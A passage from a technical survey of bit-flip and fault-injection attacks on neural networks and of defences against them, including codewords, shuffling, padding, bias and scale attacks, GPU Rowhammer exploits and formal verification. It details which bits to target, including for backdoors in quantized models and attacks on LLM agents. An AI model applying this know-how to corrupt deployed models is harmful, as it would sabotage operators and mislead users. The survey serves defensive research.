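The codewords are rows of a Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half of their positions. With four classes and eight outputs, they could be:

| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Cat | + + + + + + + + |
| Dog | + + + + − − − − |
| Ship | + + − − + + − − |
| Truck | + − + − + − + − |

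Suppose the network sees a dog and produces the dog codeword exactly. To get the answer "cat", the attacker has to turn some of the last four outputs positive. The totals change as follows:

| Outputs reversed | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5th | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 5th and 6th | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5th to 7th | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5th to 8th | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

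With eight outputs, reversing two only produces a tie, so the attacker has to reverse three. In general, the attacker has to reverse more than a quarter of the outputs, which means 17 out of 64 or 257 out of 1,024. Short codewords don't help. With four outputs, two codewords would differ in only two positions, the same as the usual targets in a network with one output per class (1 for the right class and 0 for the others).

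The classes also share their outputs, which makes a stealthy attack harder. Weights that push the sixth output up for dogs will tend to push it up for trucks too, where it should be negative.

The main test used the stealthy attack that sends one class to another and tries to preserve all other answers. These are the results for 8-bit networks:

| Task | Outputs | Clean accuracy | Flips needed | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
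|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One per class | 92.3% | 28 | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64-value codewords | 90.3% | 282 | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | One per class | 78.4% | 10 | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128-value codewords | 75.4% | 121 | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | One per class | 75.9% | 8 | 68.6% |
| ImageNet | 2,048-value codewords | 73.3% | 145 | 50.6% |

The attacker knew the codewords and searched on the defended network, so the gains don't depend on secrecy. The attacks still eventually made the network misclassify more than 90% of the attacked class's unseen pictures. The ImageNet average probably overstates the effort a typical attack takes. The standard deviation is 366, about two and a half times the average, so a few very long attacks must account for much of the average.

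Misleading gradients may also have inflated the flip counts, as they may have done for binary networks. Tanh is almost flat near −1 and 1, so an output close to −1 has almost no gradient, even if it is the one the attacker needs to change. For an example network, Özdenizci and Legenstein plot the last layer's gradients on a scale that goes up to 1.0 with ordinary outputs but only to 0.0004 with codewords.

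Codewords have already failed as a defence against altered images. An earlier proposal reported that they cut a standard attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 29%. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues then designed an attack that targets the values before tanh, and it succeeded 98.6% of the time (*Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, 2020). On traffic signs it succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the standard attack adapted to codewords. These attacks alter images rather than weights, but a search for weight bits to flip could also target the values before tanh.

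Özdenizci and Legenstein's test of TA-LBF, the attack on a single picture, is less open to this objection because they gave the attack a loss whose gradient stays strong when an output is far from the attacker's goal. On CIFAR-10, 64-value codewords raised the number of flips it needed from about 5 to 74 and cut its success rate from 100% to 72%. They couldn't get this attack to work on their larger networks, so the evidence comes from one small ResNet-20.

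Özdenizci and Legenstein didn't test an untargeted attack, and there is little reason to expect much protection from one. Their attack on one class left the CIFAR-10 network classifying fewer than half of the pictures from other classes correctly, and most of this drop came early in the attack. They count the drop as a success because it exposes the attacker, but it is also what an attacker who only wants to ruin the network is trying to achieve.

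The tests of random flips covered only the last layer. A ResNet-50 with 1,024 outputs kept its full 72.7% accuracy with 30% of that layer's bits wrong. Scattered errors largely cancel because so many outputs contribute to each total. An error in an earlier layer can change many outputs together, and codewords help much less there.

### Shuffling the channels

Suppose two hidden neurons send 3 and 5 to a neuron with weights 2 and 1, which gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. If the software stores the second hidden neuron first and swaps the two weights, the sum is 1 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 again. The same works for a whole layer. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list without changing its values. If a layer computes f(Wx + b) and the next one multiplies the result by V, then

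V f(Wx + b) = (VPᵀ) f(PWx + Pb)

This holds because f treats each value separately and PᵀP = I. The function stays the same, but the rows of W, the entries of b and the columns of V move to new addresses.

A permutation is a special case of the orthogonal matrices used for rotation, but it moves values without mixing them. After shuffling, an outlier channel is still an outlier and a single point of failure still exists at a new address, so shuffling helps only if the attacker's flip hits the old address.

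*HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a software defence that loads the weights in shuffled order, so the original layout never appears in memory, and reshuffles them while the network is running. Layers joined by a skip connection have to share one order, because the network adds their outputs channel by channel. The first layer's inputs and the last layer's outputs keep their original order.

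A layer with n channels has n! possible channel orders, or about 10^89 for 64 channels. The protection is weaker than this number suggests, because the attacker may need to find only one weight. In a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, a given weight can end up in only 64 × 64 = 4,096 places.

Gongye and colleagues rely more on shuffling the weights often than on the number of possible orders. They assume the attacker can locate the critical bit immediately after each shuffle but needs dozens of seconds to prepare the flip. Shuffling every second would then make the flip hit whichever weight has moved into the critical bit's old location.

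Even so, some flips will hit a sensitive weight by chance, and later shuffles move the corrupted weight without repairing it. To detect this, HammerDodger keeps 20 pictures with their correct output scores and runs one of them after each batch of queries. If the average difference from the recorded scores over the 20 pictures is too large, the software reloads the network from disk.

For each of three 8-bit ResNets, the team prepared 20 sets of bit flips that could each reduce the unshuffled network to guessing. They tried 4,000 shuffles per network. Shuffling alone kept average accuracy high but left a wide gap between the best and worst cases. With a strict reload threshold, all three networks lost little or none of their original accuracy.

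Shuffling and monitoring reduced the number of pictures processed per second by 0.8% to 1.4%. Reloading takes more time, but it slowed the ImageNet network by less than 10%. The check uses 20 pictures, which can cover at most 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a stealthy attack on a class they don't cover could leave every recorded score almost unchanged. Gongye's team tested only untargeted attacks.

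### Padding and decoys

*ObfusBFA*, first released in 2025 and published at the hardware-security conference HOST in 2026, shifts where weights are stored by inserting dummy neurons and layers that don't change the network's output. A dummy neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, and a dummy layer multiplies its input by the identity matrix. If a dummy neuron has 64 inputs, the weights stored after it in that layer move by 64 places.

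The software first uses gradients to list the most sensitive weights, then inserts dummies before them and at random elsewhere. It repeats the gradient search and accepts the new layout only if no sensitive weight sits at an address from the old list. This takes less than half a second, and the paper suggests repeating it about every ten minutes. The software also protects the program code by inserting instructions that do nothing.

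The padding itself can be vulnerable. A bit flip in a dummy neuron's incoming weight has no effect while the neuron's outgoing weights are zero, but a flip in a dummy layer can affect the rest of the network because the layer passes on all its values.

Ten chosen bit flips reduced an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.8% to 0.1%, but did not reduce the padded version's accuracy, which was still 69.5% after 156 flips. Padding cut the success rates of four targeted attacks on image classifiers from 77–100% to at most 21.4%. It also stopped BitHydra, an attack that makes language models produce extremely long answers, on all three models tested, the largest of which was Llama-2-7B.

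All these tests aimed the flips at the old addresses. The paper's adaptive attacker also flips the neighbouring bits, up to 11 positions on either side. This lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by at most 9.3 points, and the success rates of targeted attacks stayed below 23%. But if padding moves a weight by dozens of places, a window of 11 will miss it. The test shows that guessing nearby is a poor strategy, but it is little evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker who learns the new layout. The test of *Aegis* was much harder, since the attacker could hit any chosen weight and lacked only the random draws. So the lower attack success rates that *ObfusBFA* reports in a direct comparison with Aegis don't show that padding is the stronger defence.

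Padding changed clean accuracy by at most 0.02 points. It added less than 1% to running time in one of the paper's analyses, but between 5.2% and 7.3% in its tests with more than 100 flips.

NeuroPots, a 2023 defence, gives the attacker false targets instead of hiding the real ones. As *ObfusBFA* describes it, the designer creates "honey neurons" that look unusually vulnerable, so a search for sensitive bits will tend to pick them. A checksum detects the change, and the software restores the weights from a clean copy in protected memory. The defence reportedly reduces accuracy by 1.4% and takes 9.7% more time. An attacker who could tell the decoys from ordinary neurons could leave them out of the search.

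### If the secret leaks, or any flip will do

Codewords limit the effect of a bit flip, regardless of who causes it, while shuffling and padding only make the flip miss its target. Aegis does some of both. Exits before the damaged layer are safe even from an attacker who knows the design, and choosing an exit at random hides which one will produce the output.

| Design | What the attacker must not know | How long it stays useful | What remains if it leaks |
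|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Which exits a query will use | One query | Exits before the damaged layer |
| Codewords | Nothing | Not applicable | The full measured gain |
| HammerDodger | Where a weight will be when the flip lands | About a second | The output check |
| ObfusBFA | Where the dummies are | About ten minutes | Almost nothing until the next change |

Changing the layout often makes it easier to keep secret, because information about the last layout soon goes out of date. *ObfusBFA* reports that an attempt to recover the layout through a side channel was only 0.7% accurate. This result is encouraging but covers only one method of spying. An attacker who could read the weights directly from memory would only need to repeat the search before the layout changed again.

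An attacker can sometimes get around a coded defense without knowing the code. *DeepNcode* (2024) stores weights as longer codewords so that a decoder can repair bit flips. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* considers an attacker who doesn't know this code but can see the decoded weights. By watching how those weights change, the attacker can find bit flips that turn one valid codeword into another whose weight has the opposite sign.

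Shuffling and padding turn chosen flips into random ones, so they protect a network only as well as it tolerates random flips. Quantized image classifiers usually tolerate a few dozen, but FP16 networks are much more fragile. These defences also move whole weights without changing the order of the bits inside them, so a weak memory cell that held the top exponent bit of one weight will probably hold the top exponent bit of another after the move. The *GPUHammer* experiment suggests that it would hardly matter to an attacker which weight was there. RREC, a related defence that *ObfusBFA* mentions, rotates the bits within each weight, which would at least move the dangerous bit.

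Quantization doesn't fully solve the problem either. Shuffling a layer's biases changes their order but leaves them in the same block of memory, so it doesn't hinder an attacker who can use a flip anywhere in the block. *ObfusBFA* excludes from its scope attacks that flip arbitrary bits in weights or biases, on the grounds that they fall outside the classical definition of a bit-flip attack.

Protecting the most critical bits may not stop an attack, even when the defender knows exactly which bits they are. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested an idealized defence for language models that use tools and carry out tasks. The defence made the bits that the attack had ranked as most critical impossible to flip, but the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model tested.

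## Do these designs hold against an attacker who aims elsewhere?

Nearly all the attacks described so far flip bits in quantized weights, which make up most of a quantized network's stored bits. An attacker can instead target the biases and normalization weights, which stay in wide formats. Other targets are the few shared scales that every layer depends on and the ordinary program code that runs the network. A design that protects the quantized weights may not protect any of these.

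### Why a bias is an easier target than a weight

A layer with 8-bit weights and activations adds up many products, and the total soon becomes too large for 8 bits, so the hardware keeps it in 32 bits. Inference software stores the bias as a 32-bit integer in the same units because the bias is added to that total.

Suppose a layer's weights have a scale of 0.01 and its activations a scale of 0.05. Each integer step in the total is then worth 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so a bias of 0.2 is stored as the integer 400. Flipping bit k changes the bias by 2^k × 0.0005. If the layer's outputs also use a scale of 0.05, they can't exceed 127 × 0.05 = 6.35. Flipping any of the top 18 bits changes the bias by more than that, so an attacker who flips a bit at a random position has a better than even chance of pushing the channel out of range, even without knowing the original bias.

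The worst bit flip in one of the layer's weights changes that weight by 1.28. It can do about as much damage as a bias flip only when the activation multiplied by that weight is near its maximum. The bias error occurs on every input and, in an image network, at every position in the image.

To measure the difference, Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in each tensor of six convolutional networks and recorded the squared change in the final scores. A flip in a typical bias tensor caused between 65 and 12,000 times as much change as one in a typical weight tensor, depending on the network. In ResNet-18, a flip in a high-precision tensor typically altered 54% of the activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in the quantized weights.

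Random tests miss this because the 32-bit tensors hold so few of the parameter bits. When the team flipped up to 64 bits spread evenly over all the parameters of ten models, the median accuracy of most models hardly changed. DS-CNN, a tiny speech-command network, is an exception that fits this explanation because 9.7% of its parameter bits are in 32-bit tensors. Random flips reduced its accuracy to chance in 33.4% of runs.

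### CoarseHammer against ten models

Abumandour's team used this finding to build CoarseHammer, an attack that flips random bits only in the high-precision tensors. With at most 32 flips, it reduced the accuracy of each of the six convolutional networks (22,600 to 23.5 million parameters) to chance in at least 89.8% of runs. With at most 64, it did the same to each of the four language models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) in at least 81.5% of runs.

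Successful runs needed few flips, with a median of 14 for ResNet-50, the hardest convolutional network to break, and 24 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the hardest language model. Language models take more flips to break because their normalization weights are floating-point numbers, and flipping a fraction bit in one does little harm. On four of the smaller networks, progressive bit search needed 6 to 19 carefully chosen flips, while CoarseHammer's median was 2 to 4.

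The flip count also understates the attacker's advantage. Progressive bit search selects specific bits to flip, but Rowhammer can flip only bits stored in weak memory cells. CoarseHammer can use a weak cell that stores any bit of the tensor. In simulated memory with one weak cell per 100 million, it reduced networks to guessing in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks on the weights never did.

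The earlier attacks sometimes did better when the goal was a smaller loss of accuracy. For a 10% relative drop, DeepHammer beat CoarseHammer in 4 of 24 combinations of network and memory quality.

### What the defences changed

Abumandour's team then repeated the attack on networks with a defence in place. They also tested narrower weights.

| Change to the network | Tested on | Runs that ended at guessing | Median flips |
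|---|---|---|---|
| Range restriction, one bound per layer | Six convolutional networks | Same as without it | Not given |
| Range restriction, one bound per channel | ResNet-50 | 66.5% (89.8% without) | Not given |
| Range restriction, one bound per channel | The other five | 96.8–100% | Not given |
| Aegis | ResNet-18 | 100% | 6 (4 without) |
| Aegis, trained on this attack | ResNet-18 | 99% | 10 |
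| 6-bit weights | ResNet-8, ResNet-18 | 98.1%, 97.1% | Not given |
| 4-bit weights | ResNet-8, ResNet-18 | 98.7%, 94.6% | Not given |
| 6-bit or 4-bit weights | Llama-3.2-3B | 96% for both | Not given |

Range restriction added almost no protection against the huge values from a corrupted bias, as in Ma and Bloom's networks. Ranger clips activations to set bounds, but in 91% of the activation layers those bounds were the two ends of the range that the layer's integers can represent. The integer format already clips the damaged channel to that range, and the channel then sits at its limit on every input.

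Setting out-of-range values to zero might work better than clipping them to the bound, which is all Abumandour's team tested. The threshold would have to be below the layer's maximum, as in FT-ClipAct, because once the integers have saturated, a corrupted value is identical to a genuine maximum. The team's stricter version of clipping, with separate bounds for each channel after every operation, made a clear difference only to ResNet-50.

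Aegis protects a query by answering from an exit that comes before the damage. Most of CoarseHammer's targets in ResNet-18 are in the first convolution and the first group of blocks, which feed at least eight of the nine exits, so damage there leaves at most one exit unaffected. In Aegis's own evaluation, progressive bit search needed up to 38 times as many bit flips against the defended network. Against CoarseHammer, the factor was 1.5, or 2.5 after the exits had been trained on that attack.

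Storing weights in fewer bits doesn't help, even with the binary weights that raised the number of bit flips needed to break ResNet-20 from 28 to 541, because the biases and normalization weights stay the same. Abumandour's team argue that making the remaining tensors binary too would greatly reduce accuracy, but they didn't attack a binary network to confirm that it is vulnerable.

Constantly changing the weights doesn't help much either. In another test, the victim network kept training for 50 rounds while the attacker flipped up to four bits per round. Training changed as many as 40.1% of the INT8 weights, which would make any precomputed list of weight bits out of date, but four of the six networks still ended at random-guess accuracy in every run. ResNet-18 ended there in only 92% of runs and ResNet-50 in 44%, because training repaired some of the damage between flips.

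The arithmetic suggests two remedies, both untested. The first is to store the example's bias of 400 in 16 bits instead of 32, which would cut the number of bits whose flips exceed the layer's range from 18 to two. The second, for language models, is the rotation method QuaRot, which multiplies the normalization weights into the next layer and so removes CoarseHammer's main target in these models. Some models would still have attention biases, and all would still have scales.

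### Limits of the attack

CoarseHammer also worked when carried out with Rowhammer on a real server. Nine of the ten models ended with a median accuracy no more than 0.3 points above guessing. The tenth, ResNet-50, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for guessing. Stray bit flips crashed the program in fewer than 3% of runs on the convolutional networks.

The attacker has to know the network's architecture and be able to disturb the memory that holds the tensors. Some accelerators keep small tensors in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer doesn't reach. T-BFA, a 2020 paper on targeted attacks, assumed that biases and normalization parameters are stored this way. Abumandour and colleagues note that lasers and co-tenants on shared programmable chips have caused faults in on-chip memory, but they didn't test their attack with either method.

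The attack is also easy to notice because it makes the network answer at random. These experiments don't show that random flips in a bias can plant a backdoor or make the network misclassify one chosen class.

### Scales

CoarseHammer doesn't change the quantization scales, but corrupting a scale may do more damage than corrupting any other number in the network, because every weight that shares the scale changes by the same factor. In FP32, a scale of 0.01 has an exponent field of 120, or 01111000 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the scale by 2^128, and the layer's outputs overflow or all hit their limits. Flipping the lowest 1 in the field divides the scale by 256, and the layer contributes almost nothing.

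In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) identified scales as single points of failure. They flipped, one at a time, the roughly 47,000 bits in the file of a small 8-bit digit recognizer compiled for an AMD accelerator, and ran the damaged versions on the real device. A single flip in a scale could reduce the network to random guessing. Across the whole file, including instructions and configuration, between a fifth and a quarter of the flips caused a crash, a frozen device or a serious loss of accuracy. For models saved in PyTorch's deployment format, the share was about two fifths.

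Those shares come from very small files, where weights take up less of the space than in a large model. They still undermine the usual claim that quantized networks tolerate bit flips, because that claim rests on experiments that flipped bits only in the weights.

An attacker can also use scales to plant a backdoor instead of wrecking the network. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, did this to quantized vision transformers by flipping bits in both the scales and the weights. Across five architectures and two levels of quantization, 50 flips made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time, while earlier attacks typically stayed below 80%. Their attack needed 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best previous attack for an equal or better success rate.

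Neither rotation nor weight clipping limits this kind of error. Rotation spreads the effect of one stored weight over many, but the rotated weights still share a scale, and a wrong scale changes them all in proportion. Liu and Chen excluded the scales from their tests, so their flip counts of more than 100 apply only to an attacker who can't alter the scales.

### Shared exponents

Block floating point makes shared numbers much more common. In this format, a block of values has one exponent e, and each value i keeps only its own sign s_i and fraction m_i:

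x_i = 2^e × (−1)^(s_i) × m_i

Most of the arithmetic can then use cheap integer circuits. Recent chips, including NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, support it.

Flipping bit j of a block's shared exponent multiplies or divides every value in the block by 2^(2^j). With 8-bit values in blocks of 32 and an 8-bit exponent, about 3% of the stored bits belong to shared exponents, and flipping any one of them damages 32 values. Compared with one scale for a whole layer, small blocks limit the damage from one flip but give random faults far more exponents to hit.

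Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, measured how well the format tolerates random hardware faults. They injected faults into the storage and pipeline registers of an accelerator design, and used a software simulation for the language models. Performance remained stable when fewer than one bit in a billion was faulty per inference. Every language model they tested failed completely when the rate exceeded one in 100 million. They conclude that the format is not inherently resilient.

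In memory and buffers, faults in the exponents caused most of the damage, while faults in the fractions rarely caused a failure even at a rate of one in 10 million. Inside the arithmetic circuits, a wrong exponent was worse than in ordinary floating point because it biases every product in the block in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

Protecting only the shared exponents is not enough, because flips in the top fraction bits are dangerous too. Small values in a block start with a run of zeros because they are aligned with the largest value. After summing the block, the circuit counts the leading zeros to set the result's exponent. If a flip turns the first of ten leading zeros into a 1, the count drops from ten to zero and the exponent rises by ten, making the result about a thousand times too large.

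Zhang and colleagues studied accidental faults and didn't look for the most harmful flip. An attacker who could target a shared exponent would presumably do at least as much damage as random faults, so the thresholds in the study aren't evidence of safety against deliberate attacks.

### Faults in the code

A network's weights affect its output only through the program that computes with them. If a bit flip changes that program, the protection built into the weights may never take effect.

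In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that a compiler had turned into standalone programs. The attacker needs to know the network's structure, which the compiled code contains, but not its weights. Across 16 such programs, an average of 1.4 bit flips in real memory reduced the network to guessing. One flip was enough in 71.1% of the attacks, and three were enough in 95.6%.

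Quantized networks were just as easy to attack, although earlier attacks on weights had needed up to 23 times as many bit flips against them as against full-precision networks. The average program had 16,599 vulnerable bits. Many of these were the same in programs with identical structure but different weights, so retraining the network or rotating the values of its weights would leave them vulnerable. Chen and colleagues point out that defences designed for weights don't cover this kind of fault.

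Networks that run in a framework such as PyTorch, rather than as compiled programs, depend on shared libraries for their arithmetic. Abumandour's team describe an earlier attack, FrameFlip, that flips bits in such a library. One corrupted library can damage every network that uses it, regardless of architecture.

Architecture can still help a little in these cases. If corrupted code produces one wrong value in one layer, range restriction or redundancy might absorb it. But if the code skips a layer or reads the wrong data, the network computes a different function, and there is no reason to expect resistance to small errors to help.

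### Skipped instructions

On small devices, an attacker with physical access can make the processor skip an instruction without changing anything in memory. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments with this kind of attack. In early laser experiments, skipping one instruction in ReLU switched off a neuron regardless of its input. Those attacks needed 5 to 15 faults to change the prediction and became less effective as the number of neurons grew, so a larger network did help here.

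A network's size doesn't protect it when the fault hits a step that handles its whole output. Many classifiers end with softmax, which loops over the classes to turn the final scores into probabilities. Two teams used clock glitches to cut this loop short, and the classifier then gave every input the same label, even though all the earlier layers had worked correctly.

An attacker can also target operations inside the layers. Hommes and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single electromagnetic pulse could end a convolution early, corrupt the addition of a bias or change what an activation function did. Range restriction is vulnerable in the same way, because such a device clips values with a few instructions that a fault could skip.

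Most of these experiments ran small networks on microcontrollers. They show which steps can fail, but they give little evidence about a data-centre GPU that runs thousands of operations in parallel.

### Reaching all of the memory

The GPU attacks of 2026 exposed a more basic problem, which is that faults can break the separation between programs in memory. A GPU uses page tables to translate each program's addresses into physical memory locations, which keeps one customer's program out of another's data. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer to corrupt an entry in the attacker's own page table. The attacker's program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory.

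With that access, the attacker no longer needs to flip anything in the network. In one demonstration, the team changed a single branch in NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic library in GPU memory, and the accuracy of image classifiers fell from as much as 80% to zero. In another, they read a language model's weights. They also took full control of the host computer.

Every measure of resistance in this field assumes that the attacker can flip only a limited number of bits. An attacker who can write anywhere can change 5,000 bits as easily as 13, or replace the network. Secret layouts don't stop this attacker either, because the attacker can read the current layout and act on it before the next shuffle.

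Lin and colleagues worked on an RTX A6000 with error-correcting memory switched off. Two other attacks from the same spring, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also target page tables, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes them as giving access to the host's memory. They work only with the IOMMU disabled, which is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. In August, another attack, GPUThor, got past error correction on four NVIDIA workstation cards, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026).

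No choice of number format, activation function or wiring prevents any of this. A resistant network still helps against accidental faults and against an attacker who manages only a few bit flips in the wrong place.

### What a proof can offer

Experiments can only show that a particular attack failed. A proof could rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones that nobody has thought of. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built a tool that tries to prove the following. Take a region of inputs I, such as all pictures within a small distance of a test image, and let g be the class the network gives them. Let N_ρ be the network after a change ρ that flips up to n bits of any one parameter. Then

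argmax N_ρ(x) = g for every x in I and every such ρ

This means that no permitted flip changes the label of any input in the region. Checking the flips one by one takes a lot of computation. A network with 109,700 8-bit parameters has 877,600 possible single flips, and about 17.8 million ways to flip up to four bits of one parameter. If the attacker may flip one bit in each of two parameters, there are about 385 billion combinations.

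The tool, BFAVerifier, avoids most of this work:

1. It replaces one parameter with an interval that contains every value the flips could give it.
2. It computes upper and lower limits for each neuron, layer by layer, that hold for every input in the region and every value in the interval.
3. If the score of the right class always stays above the others, the parameter is safe. If not, the tool splits the interval in half and tries again on each part.
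4. It passes the parameters that remain undecided to an exact solver, which either completes the proof or finds a flip and an input that break the network.

The limits in step 2 are deliberately cautious, so the tool can fail to prove that a safe parameter is safe, but it never labels a dangerous one safe. The exact solver settles the unproven cases if it has enough time, but the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast on every large instance. The experiments stopped each check after an hour.

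The table combines Zhang and colleagues' results for networks with ReLU activations. The first row covers single flips in 8-bit networks on exact test images. The other rows also include up to two and up to four flips in the same parameter.

| Task | Parameters | Checks | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, six small networks | 8,280–52,460 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
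| Digits, two larger networks | 109,700 and 129,900 | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,300 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

In the collision-avoidance results, at least 98% of the parameters were safe on average for every property checked, but in most cases the tool found a flip in one of the others that broke the property. A network can therefore have a single point of failure even when 99.9% of its parameters are safe.

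Greater size did not consistently make the small networks safer. With three hidden layers, the tool proved safety for none of 20 images at 10 neurons per layer, 11 at 30 and all 20 at 50. With five hidden layers, it proved safety for none at 10, all 20 at 30 and none at 50, where every image had a harmful flip.

Even when such a search proves nothing, it has an advantage over progressive bit search because it doesn't rely on gradients, so a design can't pass by making its gradients misleading. The parameters it leaves undecided are also guaranteed to include every dangerous one, so an operator knows which to protect. In the larger digit networks, these were often around 0.1% of the parameters.

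The guarantee has a serious gap, however. The tool covers biases but assumes they have 4 or 8 bits, like the weights, while real inference software usually gives them 32. It also assumes each layer's scale stays intact. CoarseHammer or a bit flip in a scale could therefore ruin a network that the tool has verified. Zhang's team say the tool could handle floating-point parameters by using wider intervals, but they haven't shown that it would still prove much.

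Scale is the other obstacle. The largest networks tested had about six million parameters, and the comparison that included them covered only a sample from each layer. On the networks with 109,700 and 129,900 parameters, the interval stage alone took an average of about 12 minutes for a single exact image and about 34 minutes for the neighbourhood around one. Llama-2-7B has more than 50,000 times as many parameters as either network. The threat model also limits the attacker to one parameter per attack, while the median successful CoarseHammer run on ResNet-50 used 14 bit flips.

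### What a fair test requires

An experiment should expose every stored number that affects the output to faults, including biases, normalization weights, scales and embeddings, as well as the defence's own data, such as activation bounds, codewords or the sign pattern of a rotation. If the designers assume that some of these sit in protected memory, they should count that memory as part of the defence's overhead. Before trying any clever attack, experimenters can find weak spots with little compute by flipping random bits in one tensor at a time, as Abumandour's team did. Spreading the same flips over the whole network hides those weak spots.

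The attacker should also know the defence, including its settings, and lack only a key or the random numbers drawn during operation. Someone also has to redesign the attack around the defence instead of reusing an old method, and nobody has yet reported doing so for rotated networks or lookup tables. The most useful results tend to come from teams other than the defence's designers, who have little reason to want the attack to succeed.

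CoarseHammer attacked Aegis with the flips it had drawn for the undefended network, so an attack designed for Aegis would need at most six flips.

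## What do these designs cost, compared with error correction and runtime checks?

A defence can reduce accuracy, use more memory, slow every query, or require training a new network. Some defences also need a new chip, or software that replaces the standard routines for running a layer. Binary networks and lookup tables need training from scratch, so they don't help someone who wants to run a published language model. Rotation can be applied to a trained model and hardly changes its output, but it adds computation to every protected layer on every query. Error-correcting memory and runtime checks mostly leave the network unchanged but use extra memory or time.

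### Four defences on one GPU

Liu and Chen compared the overhead of rewiring, QuaRot, their own rotation and a checksum method called RADAR, using the same inference program and an NVIDIA H200 data-centre GPU for each. The four test models ranged from OPT-125M to Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. All had INT8 weights and 16-bit activations, and the GPU handled eight prompts at a time.

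A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, which is called decode. The GPU has to fetch every weight from memory in both phases. With eight prompts of 2,048 tokens, it applies each fetched weight to 16,384 tokens in prefill but to only eight in each decode step. Decode therefore spends much of its time waiting for weights, and a defence that reads them all a second time slows it badly.

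| Defence | Added storage | Added prefill time | Added decode time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewiring | 1.4% | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |
| RADAR | 0.05% | 2.2% to 4.9% | −1.4% to 131% |
| QuaRot | 0.02% to 0.10% | 14% to 68% | 4.1% to 15% |
| Liu and Chen's rotation | 0.10% to 0.58% | 5.2% to 14% | 0.5% to 9.8% |

The −1.4% is presumably noise, since adding a checksum can't make a model faster. Each timing is the average of only five runs, so a difference of a percent or two means little.

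Without a defence, Qwen2.5-7B took 912 milliseconds for prefill and 35.7 for each decode step. At that speed, a 300-token answer takes about 11.6 seconds. Liu and Chen's rotation would add 0.6 seconds, QuaRot 0.8, RADAR 13 and rewiring 17.

Rotation adds only about 0.6% to the arithmetic of a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs. Most of the delay probably comes from moving activations and starting extra GPU programs, so better software could reduce it.

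Liu and Chen warn against reading these figures as the costs of the original rewiring and RADAR methods. They wrote GPU versions of both and left out RADAR's recovery step, which runs only after an alarm. Rewiring's designers tested much smaller transformers on a desktop graphics card and a Jetson Nano board, and noted that their modified layers lacked optimized library support. RADAR's designers timed it on a simulated Arm processor running ResNets. Liu and Chen may also have put more effort into speeding up their own method than into speeding up its rivals.

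### Error-correcting memory

The usual form of error-correcting memory adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, forming a 72-bit codeword. The memory controller can repair any single flipped bit in a codeword and detect any two. *UniCASE* (Hassan and Rehman, 2026) puts the overhead at 12.5% more raw memory.

This protection covers everything in the memory, including the biases, scales and program code that most architectural designs leave unprotected. It doesn't change the network's accuracy and needs no retraining. It doesn't stop faults that hit the arithmetic circuits or make a processor skip an instruction.

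After GPUHammer, NVIDIA recommended turning error correction on. Lin and colleagues note that this can slow cards like the A6000 and reduces their usable memory, and that Amazon and Google let cloud customers turn it off. The eight flips they found were in eight different memory rows, so probably no codeword contained two of them, and error correction would probably have repaired them all.

Error correction fails when several flips land in the same codeword. Three flips can look like one flip somewhere else, so the controller changes a correct bit without raising an alarm. *SANAI* reports that the decoder for a stronger code, which repairs two flips per block, silently made a wrong repair 44% to 47% of the time when a block had more than two flips. GPUThor has already bypassed error correction on real hardware.

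Codes that can repair more bit flips need more memory. Rahaman and colleagues give the approximate number of check bits as t × log₂ n, where t is the number of flips the code can repair and n is the length of the codeword. For 64 bits of data, each extra repairable flip takes about seven more check bits, so repairing four flips would add about 44% to the memory.

Their conclusion that error correction is ineffective against chosen flips goes too far. The attacker needs to find several weak cells in the same codeword, which is much harder than finding one weak cell that stores part of an important weight.

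### Checksums and longer codewords

RADAR uses far less memory because it only detects errors. It divides a layer's weights into groups (512 weights each in the H200 test) and stores a two-bit signature for each. While the model runs, software recalculates the signatures from the weights in memory. If one doesn't match, RADAR suppresses the whole group because it has no copy of the original weights. According to figures quoted in *DeepNcode*, RADAR detected 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18 and added less than 1% to the computation.

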